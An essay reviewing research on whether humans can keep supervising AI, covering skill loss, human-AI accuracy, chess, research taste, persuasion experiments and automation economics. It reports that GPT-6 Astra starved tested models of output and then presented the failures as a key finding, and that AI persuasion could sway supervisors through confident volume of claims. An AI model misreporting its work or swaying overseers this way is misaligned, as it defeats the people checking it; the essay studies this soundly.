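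Both results may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the time the researchers retested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital thinking of abandoning the software, but it is less reassuring about supervisors, who work with the system every day and so have more in common with the Polish doctors.

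### Programmers who didn't write the code

An experienced endoscopist can lose a skill that a beginner has not yet formed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that randomised experiments have mostly tested people who are still learning. Whether someone is a beginner also depends on the task, since even a senior programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar tool.

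In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the chatbot group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The chatbot group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

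The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a supervisor of AI-written code probably needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. The four who delegated all the coding finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

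Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people can find faults in code they produced with AI, which is closer to supervision. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot, and for a third task only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task. They did not tell participants about this step beforehand, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

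| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The participants saved time by using the chatbot and lost only some of their understanding. They knew the chatbot's code much better than code they had never seen. They had written the prompts, put the code in place and corrected it until it passed the researchers' tests. Someone who reads an agent's finished work has usually done much less, and may find errors at a rate closer to 67% than to 80%. Oertel and colleagues did not test this, but they cite an experiment in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent remembered and understood much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

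People were not always aware of the difference. Of 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same score for the code they had written alone and the code from the chatbot. Ten admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

Smaller studies found no clear loss. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 15 people in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, improved performance without changing how well participants understood the existing code. Another, with 21 people, found no major difference in understanding overall, though participants who let the AI lead struggled to apply what they had learned. Studies this small could easily miss an effect like the one Shen and Tamkin found. All of these experiments were short, and Shen and Tamkin, like Oertel and colleagues, used chatbots far weaker than today's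 agents. A better model makes fewer mistakes for people to catch, but it also gives them less reason to get involved.

AI can help people learn, too. In a randomised experiment, Reyes found that students who had used AI wrote better essays without it a week later. The improvement was larger for students who had AI explain concepts than for those who had it generate text. Lira (2025) also found that people who practised writing with AI did better on a later writing test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice work but worsened their later unaided work. A tutor designed to guide the students largely avoided this harm.

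These experiments suggest that people learn from AI when they still do much of the thinking. But employers mostly pay people to finish tasks, and the programmers who finished fastest in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were among those who learned least.

Experienced workers may also gain some skills as they lose others. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*. About 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and developers also reported learning new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and someone who can build more with an agent's help can't necessarily tell when the agent has built something badly.

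### Who trains the next supervisors?

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Software companies may now be in the same position, because their senior programmers learned by writing a lot of the routine code that agents can now write. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of generative AI on the skill that jobs require, but the workers they studied had mostly trained before it existed.

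Interviews with junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest that training is already changing. Most of them said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error. One felt they would never be as good as someone who grew up without AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Seniors may be glad to spend their time on harder questions, but they often discover from a simple one that a junior has misunderstood something basic.

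Beginners also need someone to hire them, and the evidence on hiring is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a Head Topics report of November 2026. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

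The French figures are consistent with firms keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. That would be worrying, because firms would save money immediately but the shortage of experts would appear only years later. Each firm also has a reason to leave training to others, since competitors can hire away the people it trains. The Canadian figures suggest a more ordinary explanation, that a general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Both could be happening to different degrees in different countries. None of these studies measures whether enough people are becoming experts. Even with steady hiring, there could be too few experts if junior staff never practise the skills they will need.

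### How pilots and reactor operators stay in practice

Aviation and nuclear power have faced Bainbridge's problem for decades, and they have kept automation while requiring people to practise. Gan and Gan describe the American rules. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must perform the job on at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every licensee takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

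Regular practice seems to preserve a skill, even when people no longer do the whole of the old job. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor of how well a pilot flew an approach by hand than total flight experience was. In medical education, simulators combined with deliberate practice have taught some specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An employer could therefore automate most of a task and still keep its supervisors competent through regular practice.

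Aviation gives less reason to expect that employers will do this voluntarily. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Three years later a government auditor found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand, and could not easily find out how often they did it.

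In simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. People who supervise AI mostly need thinking skills, which are hard to rehearse when the possible errors are so varied. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen, and that training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Reactor operators can at least practise for a list of known emergencies, whereas people supervising a general-purpose agent might have to catch a mistake in a contract one day and in a database the next.

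Regular work without AI may not be enough either. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without the software, and their detection rate still fell. If it fell because their attention had slipped, more of the same work might not have restored it. A periodic test like the one for reactor operators would at least reveal the problem.

Gan and Gan also give an economic reason to expect organisations to practise too little. In their model, human experts and an automated checker both check an organisation's work. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In a numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker is working. But the organisation with the better checker stops routine practice altogether, and when the checker fails,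 its staff at first catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in the organisation with the worse checker.

These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and don't describe any real company. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs more than they expect it to save. A rule that requires a minimum level of skill changes that calculation, provided it leaves enough time for training. If people lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to become effective, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum.

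Most work that AI agents now do has no such rule. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. A software company could schedule AI-free days and test its reviewers every year without waiting for a law, but it would then work more slowly than competitors that did neither.

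## Does a human supervisor improve on the AI alone?

Supervisors improve the outcome only if they step in at the right moments, and someone can be good at a task without being good at judging when to step in. A hospital could therefore fully maintain its doctors' skills and still get worse results by letting them overrule its software.

The claim that people and AI work better together can mean two things. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human augmentation when the pair does better than the human alone, and human-AI synergy when the pair does better than either alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, augmentation is enough to justify buying the software. A hospital that is free to choose needs synergy to justify using both, because otherwise patients would be better off with whichever of the two is more accurate.

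### How a careful supervisor can lower accuracy

Suppose software sorts 100 scans into "healthy" and "suspicious" and gets 90 right. A doctor reviews them all and overrides the software on ten. Four of these overrides correct errors, but the other six change right answers to wrong ones, so the final total is 88 right. If the doctor alone would have got 80 right, the pair does better than the doctor alone but worse than the software alone.

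The doctor in this example isn't careless. They caught four real errors, which they may remember for years as proof that the software needs watching, but they may never find out about the six they introduced.

When there are only two possible answers, supervision raises accuracy only if more than half of the supervisor's overrides are correct. If a share p of n overrides are correct, the number of right answers changes by np − n(1 − p), or n(2p − 1). The doctor made ten overrides, four of them correct, so the number of right answers fell by two. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged. Supervision then raises accuracy only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce.

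This rule treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a supervisor who changes the AI's "healthy" to "suspicious" does more good than harm as long as more than one in eleven of these changes is right. Changes from "suspicious" to "healthy" would have to be right more than ten times in eleven. So a hospital could reasonably keep a supervisor who lowers overall accuracy, if they catch enough tumours the AI missed to outweigh the unnecessary biopsies they add.

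Overriding the AI correctly gets harder as the AI improves. If the software misreads 10% of scans, a doctor who overrides it at random will be right one time in ten. To be right more than half the time, the doctor has to find scans that the software is over five times as likely as usual to misread. If it misreads only 1% of scans, the figure rises to over fifty times. The doctor also can't just follow their own judgement whenever they disagree with the software, because the pair would then be exactly as accurate as the doctor alone.

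### What the experiments found up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that had measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together outperformed the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. They did worse than the better of the human alone or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

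The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case. Where the human was better than the AI, the pair beat them both, by 0.46 over the human. Where the AI was better, adding the human cost 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, and its results show both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
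| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. People who spot fake reviews with 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, have little basis for deciding whether to overrule more accurate software.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did better by 0.19. There were too few results on creation to be sure this gain is real, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be chance. A likely reason is that people and AI can divide creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine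 parts. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and the small average gain they showed could be chance.

How well people supervised the AI did not change significantly when it explained its answer or when it stated how confident it was, although many researchers had hoped that both would help.

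The newest of these experiments came out within about seven months of ChatGPT's release, and about 85% of the results concerned decisions, often made by crowdworkers or students on tasks designed for the laboratory. We can therefore infer little from the average of −0.23 about a programmer working with a 2026 agent. The finding about who is better alone probably matters more today, because as models improve, more tasks fall into the group where human involvement lowered the score.

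### Doctors with stronger models

Medical studies have since provided better tests, with practising doctors and language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could use only their ordinary resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use it may have gained so little partly because they had to write their own prompts, while the researchers wrote a careful one for GPT-4's solo run.

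Later trials found that AI helped doctors more, but doctors using AI did not outperform the AI alone. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to treat or investigate patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured process with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% to 85% with this process, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show that it outperformed clinicians using the process.

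All of these trials used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and decided what to record. That favours the AI, because a doctor in a clinic also has to notice signs such as shortness of breath. On the other hand, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are much stronger. The AI alone would probably score higher in a new trial, but we can't infer how much doctors would now benefit from using it, or how much they would improve on its answers.

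The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in real breast screening, with about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software rated each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. This is strong evidence that AI can improve on radiologists alone. The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group had its scans read only by software.

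### How chess teams stopped needing the human

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as a team. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. As Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers calculated for both players, so Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation.

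In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were good at directing the programs to examine particular positions more deeply. Kasparov noted that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. At that time the human still added a lot, and a good method of working with the computers mattered more than chess skill.

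The human's contribution then shrank as the programs improved, though there is no agreed date for when it ended. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the human in a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the AI. They expect people to stay in control of most kinds of work, so they had no reason to exaggerate the AI's advantage in chess. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, still exists, but nearly all top-level games are draws.

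In chess, people remained useful in teams with computers for at least eight years after a computer beat the world champion. Experts may therefore still have something to add after an AI beats them at a task, but chess also shows that this period can end. Other work may not follow the same timetable, since chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can play millions of practice games without harming anyone.

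### What people still add to office work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how much of its own staff's work AI can do by giving six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

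The models met 65% of the criteria, perhaps mostly the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work, so they may have saved less than 65% of the labour. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who caught this would save the whole experiment from a false conclusion.

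The second round, in November, included newer models. Two of the six models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

At Epoch, the human clearly improves on the AI alone. The scores don't show whether correcting a model's draft takes less time than doing the task from scratch, so we can't tell from them whether the AI improves on the human. The standard is also Epoch's own, and a client might accept a cluttered chart that an Epoch designer would not. Epoch has partly automated one simple chart-making task, which it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Hong and colleagues expect that as models reach the full standard on other tasks, people will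 hand those over too.

One reason people are still needed is that agents have become more capable much faster than they have become reliable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes how a Princeton team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team's measures of reliability cover four things:

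- consistency, meaning whether the agent succeeds at the same tasks every time
- robustness to small changes in its environment
- calibration, here the ability to tell afterwards whether it did the task correctly
- operational safety, which concerns whether people can recover from its failures

These qualities largely determine how hard the agent is to supervise. Suppose an agent is 70% accurate. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, people can learn which ones to give it and do the others themselves. If it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, they have to check everything. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguishes these two agents. A well-calibrated agent would also help its supervisor choose what to override by indicating which results are probably wrong.

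### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

AI has already overtaken experts at choosing which experiments to run on a given research problem, a kind of judgement that people often expect to keep. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended tasks in AI development, in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. The model described each experiment it wanted, and a separate coding agent built and ran it, so the model's own programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

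Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the lower end the model is more efficient than the standard. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal compares the AI alone with the human alone and does not test the two together. If the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data holds here, giving an expert the final say over each experiment would make the research less efficient. An expert might do better by contributing only what the models do badly. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed,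 the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

The tasks also came with a fast and precise score, which researchers often don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, had a major component that was new to the literature.

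People still seem to be better than AI at judging which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

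TASTE and IdeaTaste score models on how well they agree with human researchers, so a model with better ideas than theirs would score badly. Still, all three results suggest that people should choose the question and AI should choose most of the experiments. The Swedish trial divided the work in a similar way, with software deciding how many radiologists should read each scan and the radiologists deciding what the scan showed.

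### Two predictions about human limits

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that few kinds of mental work are like chess. They thought AI leaves people far behind only where human limitations, mainly speed, matter a lot. In many other areas, they argued, trained people already perform about as well as possible, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, a human supervisor in these areas would not become useless the way the chess player did.

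The forecasting prediction was still correct in October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its ForecastBench test. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, had an error score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). A straight-line projection had the models catching up around November 2026. AI has improved a great deal since the results were published, so we can't tell from these scores who is ahead now. The test also only partly matches the prediction, because its questions range well beyond geopolitics. Models matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction that models won't *meaningfully* outperform them.

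The claim that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy is hard to check, because nobody can rerun an election to see how much of the result was chance. Jaffe and Sherburn could rerun small AI experiments. They had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and repeated 24 of them nine times each to estimate how much error was unavoidable. The models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and that limit. AI clearly has room to improve on this kind of forecasting, but nobody asked people to make the same predictions.

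The evidence on persuasion is newer and counts much more strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After accounting for chance, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI.

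Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act against their interests. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the latter by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that the cost is small and that people often donate willingly. By their standard, the prediction about self-interest remains untested. A closer test would have to persuade people to give up something that mattered to them for no good reason, and it would be hard to run ethically.

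Even so, the results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. Trained people were not close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve in a short text conversation, and speed mattered. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The advantage also faded. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The results might differ if the persuasion happened face to face or came from someone the person already trusted.

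An AI that is this persuasive could also influence the people who supervise it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the AI had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong. The participants were members of the public who talked with the AI for about 14 minutes, and an expert reviewer with time to look things up should do better. But a supervisor who has a minute to decide whether to override an agent, and who relies on the agent's own long and confident justification, is in much the same position as the participants.

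## Will supervision last, or does full automation follow?

An employer may drop a supervisor who still improves the work, because supervisors cost money and slow things down. Whether supervision lasts therefore depends on whether it is worth the money and time, as well as on whether people or AI make fewer mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of people's jobs. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs, expect AI to replace people in virtually all jobs. Economists have built models that support each view, which differ mainly in one assumption.

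### The case that people stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the machines that changed factory work in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual. As machines took over more of the labour, factory workers moved to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar change wherever AI spreads, with a growing share of jobs consisting of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling how they do it. Specifying a task takes real work, as it does when a company pays an outside firm to write software.

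They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because badly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The example suggests that careful companies can win, but Waymo, the most careful of the three, carries customers without a human driver.

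Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action, so their view conflicts less than it may seem to with the argument that supervision gives way to full automation. They concede that requiring approval for every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so that either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They put more hope in controls that need less attention, such as periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks unusual, limits on what a system can reach, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

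Many of these controls need few people once someone has designed them. At Anthropic, automated filters already pass only about fifty transcripts a week to a human reviewer. People could therefore keep control of AI while fewer of them worked on controlling it. The share of workers doing this job will grow only if the amount of AI work that needs controlling grows faster than the amount each person can control.

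In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan says that employment in software has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, even though several new generations of tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive. He estimates that coding is about a third of a programmer's work. AI speeds up only that third, so even instant coding would let a programmer finish at most one and a half times as much.

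Narayanan expects people to move from building systems to evaluating them. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and it is hard to verify a judgment about whether an agent is good enough for a law firm or a newsroom. He compares this to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines, which still need skilled crews to navigate. But steering takes far fewer people than rowing, so the number of jobs again depends on how many more ships there are.

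Narayanan thinks an agent can't yet be general-purpose, do high-stakes work and operate without a human all at once, though it can combine any two of these. The obstacle is reliability, which his team found is improving slowly. He accepts that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement could overturn his whole framework. He also says that keeping people in control will take policy and politics, so his claim that supervision will last is partly a goal as well as a forecast.

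### The case that people become the bottleneck

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that AI will assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, but they expect systems that replace people to be far more competitive in the long run. They give the example of a company that cleans rooms. It could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but every room would still need a cleaner. If it instead built a robot that could clean a room by itself, a factory could make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once, and the number of people would no longer limit how much gets done. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning applies to virtually every job.

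The same limit applies to supervisors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company that doubles its coding agents gets twice as many proposed code changes, but its reviewers can't read twice as fast. It recommends making evidence easier to check and saving human judgement for the cases that need it most, which eases the limit but doesn't remove it.

The more agents each supervisor can watch, the less a company gains by removing its supervisors. Removing a supervisor who costs $100,000 a year and watches ten agents saves $10,000 per agent, which could decide whether the company survives against a cheaper competitor. If the supervisor watches ten thousand agents, the saving is $10 per agent, and the company might keep the supervisor as insurance. The room-cleaning argument is therefore strongest against supervisors who have to look at every piece of work, the kind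 of supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor also expect to fail. It is weaker against a small staff of monitors and auditors, unless agents regularly have to stop and wait for them.

Barnett and colleagues don't say when any of this will happen. They also claim that societies can't refuse a technology this useful, which goes beyond the economic argument. They have a commercial interest in that claim, since the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. They would like full automation to come sooner, because they expect it to bring enormous wealth, cures that greatly lengthen people's lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

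*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that the market will protect supervision. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper. The cost of checking the result rises, because it takes longer to find out whether larger tasks have succeeded, and the experts who can judge them are scarce and expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies will use the unchecked work and let hidden risks build up, rather than slow down until their checkers catch up.

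That prediction conflicts with the claim that badly controlled AI makes no business sense. Unchecked work can be very profitable if the harm appears years later or falls on someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, listing industries, from meatpacking to steamboats, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their optimism about supervision therefore depends on customers, courts or regulators making errors expensive for the company that made them.

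### What happens to the last human task

Tasks are complements when doing one better makes the others more valuable. Finding the right clauses in a contract and interpreting them correctly are complements, because neither is much use without the other. When a job's tasks are complements, automating some of them can make the person who does the rest more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, work this out for a single job. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the idea is that one bad part can ruin the whole product. The quality of the output is therefore the quality of every task multiplied together. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model in plain terms. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on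 it. If software takes over k of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on each of the others. Output is then multiplied by

θᵏ × (n / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where θ is the quality of the software's work relative to the worker's earlier quality on the same tasks.

Suppose a job has four tasks, and software takes over one of them and does it as well as the worker did. The worker now has a third more time for each of the other three, so output is multiplied by (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output would rise even if the software did the task worse, as long as it reached about 42% of the worker's old quality. Because the worker produces more, their pay may rise too. That doesn't guarantee more jobs, because if customers don't want much more of the product, the company needs fewer workers.

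Workers are most at risk of losing their jobs when only one of their tasks is left to automate. Imas imagines that automating one task costs a company $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the company saves only some of that person's time, but if no others do, it saves the whole wage. The company therefore has the strongest reason to automate the last task just when the worker who does it is most productive.

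Checks on the work could disappear just as suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps, where a company can have AI do several in a row and a person check only the final result. If AI gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, it completes all ten without an error only 35% of the time, so checking each step makes sense. At 99% per step, it completes all ten without an error 90% of the time, and a single check at the end may be enough, so a fairly small improvement in the AI could remove nine checks at once.

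Truck drivers' exposure to automation depends on which tasks their job includes. Imas thinks long-haul drivers are more at risk than management consultants, because they mostly drive, while other people load the trucks and plan the routes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who describes drivers inspecting and repairing their trucks, guarding and sometimes loading the freight, and dealing with customers and paperwork. Both descriptions probably fit some drivers. But even where Levy's description fits, a company with driverless trucks could give the inspections and paperwork to depot staff, so people could still do those tasks after the driver's job is gone.

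Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. In their model every task is a weak link, meaning that unlimited output from some tasks can't make up for slow progress in the rest. Growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more tasks. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the speed-up, and 19% higher in 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over.

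Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if machines can never do a small set of essential tasks. What machines make then becomes so cheap that people spend almost all their money on the tasks that still need a human. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, rises towards 100%. If supervising AI were one of those tasks, supervisors would be extremely well paid.

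Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the world's computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. In the model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them.

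Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not keep people in essential work indefinitely, because computing power keeps growing while the supply of human labour doesn't. Even if AI were better at everything, it could at first specialise in what it does best by the widest margin and leave the rest to people. But an essential task done only by people would fall further and further behind the others and hold back the whole economy, until it was worth spending computing power on it.

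After that, a worker is worth the computing power they save. If a year of a lawyer's work takes $30,000 of computing to replicate, no client has a reason to pay a lawyer more than that. Total output in the long run, when all work is a bottleneck, is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is all human work measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A converts computing into output. As Q grows and H stays the same, the labour share falls towards zero.

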